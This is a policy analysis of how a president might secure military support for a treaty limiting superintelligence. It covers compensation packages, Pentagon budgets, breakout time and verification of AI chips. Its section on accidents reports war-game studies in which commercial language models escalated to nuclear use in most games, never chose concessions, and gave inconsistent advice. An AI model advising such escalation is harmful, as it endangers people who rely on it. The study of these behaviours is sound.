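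The best objection to this premise is that a treaty like MIRI's would let the armed forces keep those tools. An officer who drafts orders with ChatGPT could keep using the existing model. But the armed forces would not get the better models they expected later, so they would lose the hope of staying ahead of China. Bessent called the American companies' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

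The Pentagon's top AI officer, quoted by Graham, said of calls for a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". A treaty that also bound China would not be unilateral, so the remark does not rule out support for one. But military officers would still have to believe that inspectors could catch Chinese cheating. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs similarly worried that secret Soviet nuclear tests would go undetected.

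Some officers might even prefer a treaty. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a freeze might preserve the American lead, much as the SALT I freeze stopped the Soviet Union from adding launchers. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition against an urgent shared threat, which gives the armed forces a purpose in it.

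Even so, the premise is probably true for strict limits. Officers usually want better equipment than they have, and the Pentagon has spent a year urging its staff to use general models. But the officers' loss would come in the future and depend on how fast AI would have improved without the treaty, so it would be harder to show than the loss of a missile.

### Who could block approval

Senators relied heavily on the Joint Chiefs' judgment of nuclear treaties. On an AI treaty, they could also ask other experts, such as the companies that build the models and the scientists who study them. The Pentagon buys its general models from some of these companies, so it may know less about the technology than they do. The most reassuring endorsement of an AI treaty might therefore come from someone who isn't a defense specialist.

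The companies and their investors would also have more money at stake. According to TechRadar, the companies' valuations depend on expectations of further breakthroughs. A treaty that banned more capable models would disappoint those expectations, and military contracts would be unlikely to make up the difference. By contrast, the nuclear weapons laboratories in 1963 worked for the government, which could compensate them for lost tests with other tests and new buildings.

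The companies do not all want the same thing, however. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He wrote that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Others in the industry attacked Amodei's proposal at once, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), and the next day Amazon released a large model that anyone can download and modify.

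The limits OpenAI described would rise as safety methods improved, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban. A company might support those limits but fight a ban. Its leaders may also favor shared rules partly because the rules would hold back competitors. Altman and Brockman wrote that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from being at a disadvantage.

If the leading AI companies opposed a treaty, the Joint Chiefs' support might not save it, and the president would need to satisfy the companies or defeat them. If the companies supported it, senators who wanted a reason to vote no would probably look to the military for one. A compensation deal for the armed forces would therefore matter most when the industry had already accepted the treaty or was too divided to stop it.

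Such a deal might also win over some companies. OpenAI and Google already supply GenAI.mil and could hope to sell the Pentagon more of whatever the treaty allowed. This is a guess, and the sales would have to be large to change a company's position on a treaty that limited its main product.

Voters could also weaken the military's position. Hardly any Americans followed New START, but Sanders says that in the 2026 midterm campaigns, voters "in every part of this country" responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI. He has an obvious interest in believing this. If he is right, some senators might vote for an AI treaty even if the Joint Chiefs opposed it, which few would have dared to do with a nuclear treaty.

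### Whether narrower military AI would be enough

MIRI's draft would leave the armed forces their existing general models and some room to train new ones. How much room they would have without foreign supervision follows from its limits on chips. Anyone could keep chips equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The time needed for a training run is the number of operations divided by that speed:

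- 10²² operations, the most that anyone could use without approval, would take about 630,000 seconds, or one week.
- 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit, would take about two years.

Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real times might be twice as long. Even then, the Pentagon could easily use up to 10²² operations to train a model in secret. That is probably enough for a program that recognizes vehicles in drone footage, but it is only about 1/400 of what DeepSeek-R1 needed.

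For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the Pentagon would have to give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. No military would willingly show a rival the radar signatures or satellite images that it uses to train a targeting system. Unless negotiators changed these terms, the Pentagon could in practice use only small models and existing ones for classified work.

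A treaty could instead let each country train military models in secret, but inspectors would then have trouble telling whether a secret model was a targeting system or a step toward superintelligence. Allowing more secrecy for military AI would let the president offer the Pentagon more, but it would also make each country less sure that the other was complying.

General AI is also hard to separate from military AI, because the Pentagon's ChatGPT is a version of the commercial one. The collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI with human-level general ability. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. A treaty could not simply permit everything with a military label, because a general model keeps its general abilities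 when an army buys it.

Narrow military AI could be an adequate substitute, as underground nuclear tests were after 1963, if officers mainly wanted help with particular tasks, such as finding targets or planning supplies. If they wanted to own the most capable AI in the world, narrow AI would not satisfy them, just as Clinton's laboratory program did not satisfy senators who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons.

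The Pentagon's own behavior is mixed evidence. Its staff use GenAI.mil mostly for routine work that existing models can do. But it bought access to several leading general models instead of ordering a separate program for each task, which suggests it values generality. The Pentagon's AI strategy and the administration's talk of keeping a lead make it doubtful that senior officials would be satisfied with narrow systems alone.

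The intelligence agencies might be easier to satisfy. Under MIRI's draft, they would help find the world's AI chips and watch for secret projects. That work would need money and staff, as detecting secret nuclear tests did after 1963, and funding it would compensate the agencies while also making the treaty safer.

### Cheaper ways to win consent

The simplest alternative is to exempt the military. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, leaves out national defense and lets governments decide not to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Neither text promises the armed forces any money.

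These exemptions may not have been concessions to the military. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute puts national defense outside its work. Both bodies therefore had legal reasons to exempt defense even without military objections. Both cases show that governments can agree on AI rules without promising more military spending, but not that the exemptions won anyone's support.

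A military exemption would also do more damage to a treaty on superintelligence than to the AI Act. The Act covers risks such as unfair hiring software, and exempting an army's hiring software doesn't make a company's more dangerous. Superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it. If the treaty exempted military training runs, the two armed forces could keep building it after everyone else had agreed to stop.

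Negotiators could instead exempt particular uses, such as existing models, drones and small targeting systems. But the 1963 treaty exempted underground tests, and the Joint Chiefs still wanted a promise that the government would conduct them. If Congress declared advanced AI a threat to humanity, officers might want a similar promise about their own AI budgets. However, the government was promoting military AI in 2026, so they had less reason to worry than officers whose programs were already losing support.

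A president could also offer assurances that require no spending. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI control of nuclear launches and to allow autonomous lethal force only under strict conditions. The bill also endorses aggressive adoption of AI in principle, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Slotkin thus paired restrictions with support for military AI, although her bill concerns the military's own conduct and is not an arms-control agreement. A similar endorsement in a treaty's resolution of consent might reassure some of her colleagues.

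The other cheap solution, suggested by Kreps and colleagues' theory, is a president whom hawks already trust. Trump would probably qualify because he has often said that the United States must lead in AI, but for the same reason he is unlikely to sign an AI treaty. A president who shared Sanders's views would be eager to sign but would have trouble convincing hawks that the treaty was safe.

Even a hawkish president might face demands from the Pentagon in return for supporting a treaty, as Nixon did with SALT I. But a hawkish president in the 2030s would probably want more military AI anyway, and so could promise it at little extra cost. The deal would then fail the test of whether spending rose above the baseline.

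### When a president would need a deal

Whether an AI agreement would need a compensation deal depends mostly on what it limits and who must approve it. The table gives the likely answer in four situations. These answers are inferences from the nuclear cases, since no AI treaty has yet gone through Congress.

| Agreement | Approval | What the military loses | Need for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel or pledge of human control | President alone | Very little | None |
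| Limits on new general models, signed by a president whom hawks trust | Congress | Better models later | A promise of programs the president already wants |
| The same limits, signed by a president whom hawks distrust | Congress | Better models later | Probably real additional spending |
| The same limits, with Chinese inspection of military training | Congress | Better models later and some secrecy | A deal, which might still not be enough |

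The third situation is the closest to New START. Suppose a president who had campaigned against superintelligence negotiated a treaty with China, the leading AI companies accepted it, and it was a few votes short in the Senate. Senators worried about falling behind China could then ask for money for military AI that the treaty allowed, and the president would have good reason to agree. If the companies opposed the treaty, or it was twenty votes short, the same promise would probably fail, as Clinton's did in 1999.

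In the fourth situation, money could not fully resolve the objection. A senator who did not want Chinese inspectors to see military training data would want different inspection terms, which the president would have to get from Beijing.

A president might also promise military spending that the treaty did not need in order to pass, as Kennedy may have done in 1963. The leaders of an AI treaty campaign could not be sure of winning the vote, and they might rather pay for military AI than risk losing the treaty.

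## What a package of permitted military AI could contain and cost

A president who chose to pay for the military's support could copy the 1963 package, because each of the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards has a plausible AI version. Based on what earlier deals added, such a package might cost about $0.9 billion to $4.6 billion a year. The Pentagon requested much larger increases for drones and AI for fiscal 2027 without any treaty, so it could be hard to show that a deal of this size had added anything.

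### The four safeguards in AI form

Continued work on narrow military AI would partly make up for the better general models that the armed forces would no longer get, much as underground testing partly made up for the nuclear tests banned in 1963. The heads of the services would probably ask for this work, and so would the companies that sell drones and targeting software to the armed forces.

The Pentagon has already asked for money for such systems. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists $2.3 billion for both the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders make decisions, and a related network for coordinating strikes. It also lists $4.5 billion to help autonomous systems work together and $13.5 billion for a logistics network to keep them supplied in wartime. The logistics money would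 pay for leased sites and thousands of modular containers, among other things, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

A treaty aimed at superintelligence could probably allow most of this. Cyber defense would be harder to allow. The Pentagon requested $20.5 billion for all its cyber activities, up from $15.1 billion the year before, and it wants AI to automate some of the work. But a model that can find flaws in any software is close to a general model, so a strict treaty might ban the tools that cyber officers most want.

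An AI treaty would revive the Chiefs' 1963 worry about losing scientists, although the Pentagon relies on companies for its general AI models. The Pentagon could ask for its own computers and research staff to keep access to some of that expertise. Laboratory directors would support the request, and many senators might too. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) counts 23 defense research laboratories in 22 states, so up to 44 senators represent a state with one.

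Senators could also ask the president to reverse recent research cuts. In the 2027 request, basic research falls from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion and applied research from $7.9 billion to $6.1 billion, partly because Congress provided a large one-time sum the year before. Restored research money would resemble the laboratory buildings of 1963, although most of it might be unrelated to AI.

Computers would cost far more than staff. The Pentagon has asked for $46.0 billion for what it calls an AI Arsenal: government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centers, regional centers near military commands, and portable computing for units in the field. The plan includes a "strategic training core", which a treaty like MIRI's would subject to inspection. If a treaty allowed a version of this plan, its computers might mostly run existing models.

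A reserve of stored models, chips and trained teams would be the counterpart of readiness to test in the atmosphere. It would let the United States resume development quickly if China left the treaty. The Joint Chiefs would probably ask for such a reserve, as would senators who distrusted China, and they could set deadlines like the two-month target of 1963. The reserve would also make it easier for the United States itself to break the treaty.

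This reserve is the hardest part of the package to price. The AEC expected its equipment for atmospheric testing to be fairly cheap to maintain after it was bought. But chips might go out of date sooner than aircraft did, and researchers would lose their skills without real problems to work on.

Better monitoring would address the fear of secret cheating. Intelligence agencies would ask for money to follow foreign AI projects and trace chips, and the treaty's supporters would want that work funded too. In 1963 detection and intelligence made up about 41 percent of the Defense Department's first-year safeguards budget, more than any other item. An AI version would need analysts and inspectors who could read training code. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes money for "AI-enabled intelligence reporting", which means using AI to produce intelligence rather than finding out what AI another country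 is building.

### What the Pentagon requested

A senior defense official said the fiscal 2026 budget was the first to give autonomy its own section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The Defense Department's overview of that budget discussed AI but gave no total for AI spending.

| Fiscal year | Amount requested | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
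| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems in the air, on land, at sea and under water |
| 2027 | $54.0 billion | The same category, including $39.2 billion from a one-time drone program |
| 2027 | $53.6 billion | The whole one-time drone program, including $14.4 billion for defenses against drones |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command systems, including $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal |

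These figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. They also include technology that few people would call AI. Of the $13.4 billion for 2026, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, some of which a person flies by remote control, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Only $210 million was for autonomous ground vehicles.

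Most of the growth in 2027 depends on a separate $350 billion package. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the priorities the Pentagon sought this money for. The administration wanted Congress to pass the package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget measures by simple majority.

By mid-November 2026 the package was in trouble. In July, House Republicans had proposed only $60 billion for defense by this route (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). House Republicans later told Santaliz (2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*) that the $350 billion version had no chance of passing without spending cuts. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether his party had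 the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*).

Congress was considering much smaller sums in its regular spending bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes a bill with $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, the office at the center of the Pentagon's drone plans. The House committee's bill has $1 billion for the group and $1.4 billion for a task force that works on defenses against drones, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In mid-November, Congress still had to agree on final bills by December 11 to avoid a government shutdown (Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*).

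It is harder to say how much Congress provided for autonomy in 2026. The Pentagon spread its request over 348 budget lines (Sherman 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*), and someone would have to check each line to total what Congress approved.

### Choosing a baseline

The most useful baseline is the 2027 request for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which is $14.8 billion without the $39.2 billion of one-time drone money. Most of that $14.8 billion probably pays for equipment that a treaty on general AI would allow. It also excludes the AI Arsenal, which a treaty might restrict and which Congress seemed unlikely to fund in full.

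The Pentagon used the same description for the $13.4 billion it requested in 2026, so the two years can be compared. The increase is about 10 percent, but the comparison is rough because the 2026 figure may include some one-time money.

This baseline is a request, and Congress may provide a different amount. It also leaves out most of the AI that officers use for planning and paperwork. Adding the $12.5 billion requested for AI outside the AI Arsenal would raise the baseline to $27.3 billion. But software that flies a drone could appear in both categories, and some of the $12.5 billion is for command systems, so the smaller figure is safer.

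### Three packages

Each scenario is structured like an earlier deal. The amounts are in fiscal 2027 dollars, and the first two assume the baseline stays at $14.8 billion for ten years.

| Scenario | Precedent | Extra cost per year | Extra cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small increase | About 6 percent, as in the change to the New START ten-year plan | $0.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Larger increase | About 10 percent, as in the nuclear weapons request for fiscal 2011 | $1.5 billion | $14.8 billion |
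| New program | One large new program, as after SALT I | $4.6 billion | $46.0 billion |

A **small increase** of six percent on $14.8 billion would add $0.89 billion. That would cover reversing the $0.3 billion cut in basic research and doubling the $0.5 billion that the Pentagon wants for a set of showcase AI projects. It would not pay for many supercomputers. A president might choose this package if a few senators were undecided and mainly wanted evidence that the government still cared about military technology.

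The **larger increase**, ten percent, would cost $1.48 billion a year. In 2010 the Obama administration sought this kind of increase for one year, whereas this scenario keeps it for ten. The money could cover a modest version of all four safeguards. But it almost exactly equals the difference between the 2026 and 2027 requests for autonomy, so a senator could reasonably ask whether the president was offering anything beyond normal growth.

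**New program.** SALT I is a guide to the form of this package but not its price. Laird's new work came to about 0.2 percent of planned defense spending. The same share of the Pentagon's regular request for 2027 would be about $2.2 billion, but that figure covers only the first year. The scenario therefore uses the $46.0 billion price of the AI Arsenal and spreads it evenly over ten years, though the Pentagon would probably spend most of the money early and then need more to run and replace the computers.

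The AI Arsenal provides a convenient cost estimate, but it might be a poor thing to promise because senators worried about secrecy would object to the inspections. The $13.5 billion logistics network would fit a treaty more easily. Over ten years, it would cost about $1.4 billion a year, close to the larger increase.

Even the most expensive scenario comes to about 0.4 percent of the $1.1 trillion that the Pentagon requested through regular appropriations for 2027.

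### Why these are not forecasts

The results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With the full $54.0 billion autonomy request as the baseline, the small increase would cost $3.2 billion a year instead of $0.9 billion. The Pentagon's categories are also unclear. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon's acting comptroller said that $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", but the department's own table includes $14.4 billion for defenses against drones in that total. The procurement budget includes only $4.2 billion for the AI Arsenal, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

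AI costs also change quickly. According to the same Defence Blog report, the Pentagon's AI infrastructure program had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026, so a ten-year estimate made in 2025 would have missed the largest AI item in the 2027 request. If the autonomy baseline grew by 10 percent a year, the small increase would total about $14 billion over the decade instead of $9 billion. A treaty could lower costs, since chips might become cheaper if companies stopped buying them for very large training runs.

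The biggest difficulty is that spending may rise with or without a treaty. The administration asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group in 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The requested increase is about sixty times the annual cost of the small package. The extra $3 billion in the Senate committee's bill is more than three times that cost and did not depend on any senator voting for a treaty.

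The value of a promise of extra military spending could depend heavily on a budget fight unrelated to AI treaties. If Congress approved most of the $350 billion package, officers might see little value in another billion. If it refused, the Pentagon would have a long list of unfunded programs, and a president could offer to fund some of them in return for support. That money might then be a real addition, because Congress would already have turned the programs down.

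One-time money would let Congress pay for the package before the Senate voted on a treaty, much as Kissinger wanted in 1979, but it is a poor way to keep a program going. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that stopgap spending laws do not extend one-time money, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. A laboratory director who wanted to keep researchers for ten years would prefer a smaller sum in the regular budget.

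The armed forces might also ask for something other than money, such as guaranteed access to the best existing commercial models, quick approval for permitted training runs, or a representative in the negotiations whom hawkish senators trusted, like the one Jackson chose after SALT I. Congress could let the Pentagon sign longer contracts, although the Senate committee warns that these tie up future budgets when the funding is too small. Some of these concessions would cost the Treasury almost nothing. But permission to train larger military models would weaken the treaty's limits, a harm that would not appear in any budget.

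## What spending on permitted military AI would cause

The most serious danger of funding permitted military AI is that the money could help a government break the treaty. Computers that the Pentagon bought for targeting and planning could also train the general models that the treaty bans, and the researchers it hired could switch to that work. The spending would also affect arms competition, the influence of contractors and the risk of accidents, but those effects would probably be small compared with those of the military AI that the Pentagon is likely to buy even without a treaty.

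Part of the money could make the treaty safer by paying for tools that inspectors would need, most of which do not exist yet.

### Competition in the weapons that remain

A ban on better general models would push money and engineers toward weapons the treaty still allowed, such as drones and targeting software. China might then build similar systems or defenses against them, as the Soviet Union developed its own air-launched cruise missile in the 1970s.

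Targeting software could also increase the demand for other weapons. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. The system would produce about 180 times as many targets, and no air force has enough bombs to match that increase. Commanders would want more bombs and drones to keep up, and so would their rivals.

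Those figures are only an illustration, but the Army has seen a change of similar scale. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

However, the added money may be too small to provoke China. Chinese planners would probably pay more attention to the far larger drone budget the administration has already requested. The treaty's supporters could also accept a drone race as a much smaller danger than superintelligence. That is reasonable as long as the treaty holds, but a drone race could damage relations so badly that one country leaves the treaty.

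### From permitted work to banned systems

Breakout time is how long a country would need to build what the treaty bans after deciding to break the treaty. A longer breakout time gives other countries more time to notice and respond. MIRI's draft allows a fairly short breakout time because it lets people keep their AI chips and run existing models on them. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

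The same chip can run a finished model or train a new one, so chips are the easiest resource to convert. Suppose a package included $1 billion for chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, this would buy 32,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Running at half their top speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If fast links connected them all, they could complete:

- 10²⁴ operations, the draft's upper limit, in about 17 hours.
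- 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount used for DeepSeek-R1, in about three days.
- 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about ten weeks.

Other resources vary in how useful they would be for a banned model. The judgments in this table are approximate.

| Resource | Use for a banned general model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large, connected groups of AI chips | High | The same chips run and train models |
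| Chips with slow outside links | Low | Large training runs need fast links between chips |
| Computers inside drones | Very low | They are weak and scattered |
| More efficient training methods | High | They reduce the computing that a model needs |
| Radar signatures and drone footage | Low | They cover a narrow subject |
| General text, code and AI-written training data | High | General models learn from the same material |
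| Researchers who train large models | High | Few people have their skills |
| Engineers who fit software to weapons | Moderate | They know the tools but may never have trained a large model |

Dividing the chips among several sites would not fully solve the problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. The Pentagon's plan for regional computing centers could create such a network.

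Better training methods may be a greater danger than chips in the long run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with about 5 × 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, could do this in about ten weeks at half their peak speed.

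A military program could also make the draft's limits on research harder to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, so a team could improve its methods in a small secret data center. A classified targeting project would make that work easier to hide.

People with the skills to contribute to the restricted research are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Under a treaty, many would move to other work and gradually lose those skills. A military program that employed a few hundred of them could keep an experienced team together.

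The strongest reason to doubt that the package would matter is that AI companies already own far more chips than $1 billion would buy. The treaty would leave those chips in place, and a president who wanted to break it could take them over. Extra military chips would therefore do little to shorten the breakout time if inspectors could watch them as closely as the companies' chips. The package's danger depends more on whether inspectors can see the chips than on how many there are, because in a hardened military site closed to inspectors, a government could start training weeks before anyone noticed.

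Some officers would want a short breakout time, because China would gain less from cheating if the United States could catch up quickly. This is the purpose of the reserve, but China would have the same reason to keep one. If both countries could break out within weeks, each might decide in a crisis that it was safer to do so first.

### Contractors and program offices

The companies and Pentagon offices that ran permitted programs would want the programs to continue, and could benefit from loose definitions of what the treaty allowed. For example, a company that sold planning software built on a large general model would want the government to classify the software as a logistics tool.

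In *Profits of War*, Hartung and Semler argue that the arms industry and the uniformed military promote spending that serves their own interests, often regardless of what the country's security requires. The companies lobby, donate to campaigns and hire former officials. Hartung and Semler add that Pentagon officials now also join venture capital firms that invest in military technology.

Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon, shows how an AI contractor can build influence. The Tech Transparency Project found that it had hired former staff of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. People also moved between Palantir and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military operations. Palantir spent $2.08 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, up 27 percent from a year earlier, according to Legis1.

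In fiscal 2025 Palantir won 40 percent of the unclassified money the Pentagon spent through a simplified process for buying commercial technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). But that share was only $27 million, mostly from one award. This is evidence of access to officials but does not show that Palantir has loosened any rule.

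Some contractors might even want a strict treaty. A company that sells narrow targeting software competes with general models that could do the same job, so a ban on better general models would protect its business. Companies that build general models would push for loose definitions whether or not the Pentagon received extra money. The package's effect would therefore depend on which companies it paid. Money for drone makers could create commercial supporters for the treaty, but money for general-purpose planning software would strengthen companies that wanted to weaken it.

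MIRI's draft would also let China veto exceptions, which would make it hard to loosen the rules openly. Officials in Washington would find it easier to interpret the rules generously and wait for inspectors to object.

### Accidents and escalation

Faster military AI could leave people less time to catch a mistake, and its advice might be dangerous. Two studies from 2026 tested how commercial language models behave in nuclear crises.

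Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose an action at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
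|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent |

No model chose any of the eight concession options. A model's side ended up in all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's moves.

In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying because faster weapons could give commanders less time to decide. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

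*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for single decisions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

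The answers were also inconsistent. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model only once could mistake a chance answer for considered advice.

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which explains only part of the difference between the two studies. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27 percent of 16-turn games, far below the rates Payne found. His games also pitted the models against each other in crises that one side had to win, which probably made them more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether the models were more dangerous than people.

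A model's bad advice matters only if someone follows it, and recent experiments suggest that soldiers are often skeptical. Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft and then consider advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. After adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for young members of the public with some university education. Another study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

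Distrust can also cause accidents. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew rejected the ship computer's identification of the plane as civilian. Skepticism may fade as the systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-trusted automation more often when it was consistently accurate. If the package paid for better targeting software, officers might check its output less carefully.

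Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of strikes than about bad advice. Armies have often left lawful targets alone partly because they could not find or attack them all. Software that finds many more could lead to much greater destruction even if every strike were legal. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is unclear whether armies in bitter urban wars would show more restraint without the software.

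A package would probably add only modest risk, since the United States already uses such systems in war. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US forces relied heavily on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran.

### How the money could help the treaty

The best use of the money would be to develop ways of checking compliance. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. One is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could record the chip's activity or control which other chips it connected to. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

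*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) also concluded that serious work could make rules for data centers verifiable within a few years. One plan would need special hardware in each data center and a separate facility, trusted by both countries, where they could check each other's work without revealing secrets.

Some verification methods still take far too much computing. A zero-knowledge proof would let a country show that it had run a declared program without revealing the program's contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that this takes about 500,000 times as much computing as running the program. At that rate, a chip would need almost six days to prove what it had done in one second.

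The package could also make permitted military AI safer to use. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank memo, recommends research on reliability and security, standards for buying the systems, and better training for the people who use them. These measures would address the unstable answers that Jensen and colleagues found.

Congress could pay for all of this without calling it compensation, and a well-designed treaty would need money for verification anyway. But linking the money to military support might protect it from later budget cuts, because companies that built inspection equipment would lobby for inspections.

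The money could also keep the armed forces supporting the treaty by assuring them that they could recover if the treaty failed. But the reserve of chips and researchers needed for that recovery could also let a country break out of the treaty quickly.

### Terms that could limit the harm

A president could reduce these dangers through the terms of the package, but the terms that would help most are the hardest to accept.

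Congress could pay for monitoring and defense before new weapons. This would strengthen inspections before either country had built a large new military program. The intelligence agencies would probably welcome it. The heads of the military services might not, because they would lose better models immediately and have to wait for anything they could use in combat. China might see American money for tracing chips as money for spying. It might also object to some cyber defense, because tools that find flaws in software can help an attacker too.

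End dates would make Congress vote again after, say, five years, so programs wouldn't continue just because contractors and offices had come to depend on them. But senior officers would remember the promises that presidents dropped after SALT I and want something more lasting. One compromise would be to put end dates on funding for weapons and computers but not for monitoring, which the treaty would need for as long as it lasted.

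Congress could also release each year's money only after inspectors confirmed that the Pentagon's computers had done no prohibited work. An office that broke the rules would lose its budget. The Pentagon would almost certainly refuse if Chinese inspectors had to agree, because Beijing could delay American weapons by withholding its approval. An American inspector general could do the inspections instead, but China would have less reason to trust the findings.

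Congress could instead release money for the reserve only if China broke the treaty. That would keep the breakout time longer while both countries complied. But it would give officers who wanted the reserve a reason to accuse China of cheating, and Beijing might dismiss even a well-founded accusation as a bid for money. Officers could also object that a reserve built only after a violation would come too late.

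If the United States and China each reported every year what they spent on military AI and how many AI chips their armed forces owned, that might slow an arms race that began because each overestimated the other. China might refuse because it didn't want to reveal that it was behind, and American officers might refuse to reveal where they were ahead. Spending figures would be easy to dispute, since the Pentagon spreads its funding requests for autonomy across many budget lines. Chip counts would be more useful because they bear directly on breakout time, but they would be believable only with inspections.

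Separate, inspected computing would do the most to prevent a breakout. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, connecting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not need to see the code.

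At half its peak speed, one group of 128 H100s would take about six months to reach the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing. But a training run a hundred times larger would take about 50 years on that group, compared with ten weeks on the connected chips that $1 billion could buy. To go faster, a government would have to rewire the groups, which inspectors could notice.

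Both militaries would have strong reasons to refuse this. Inspectors would enter some of their most sensitive buildings, and slow links might not carry enough satellite imagery or drone video for military work. A treaty could let each military run its most secret tasks on uninspected computers smaller than the draft's limit of sixteen H100s. It would probably also have to exempt the computers inside weapons from inspection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political obstacles to inspecting those.

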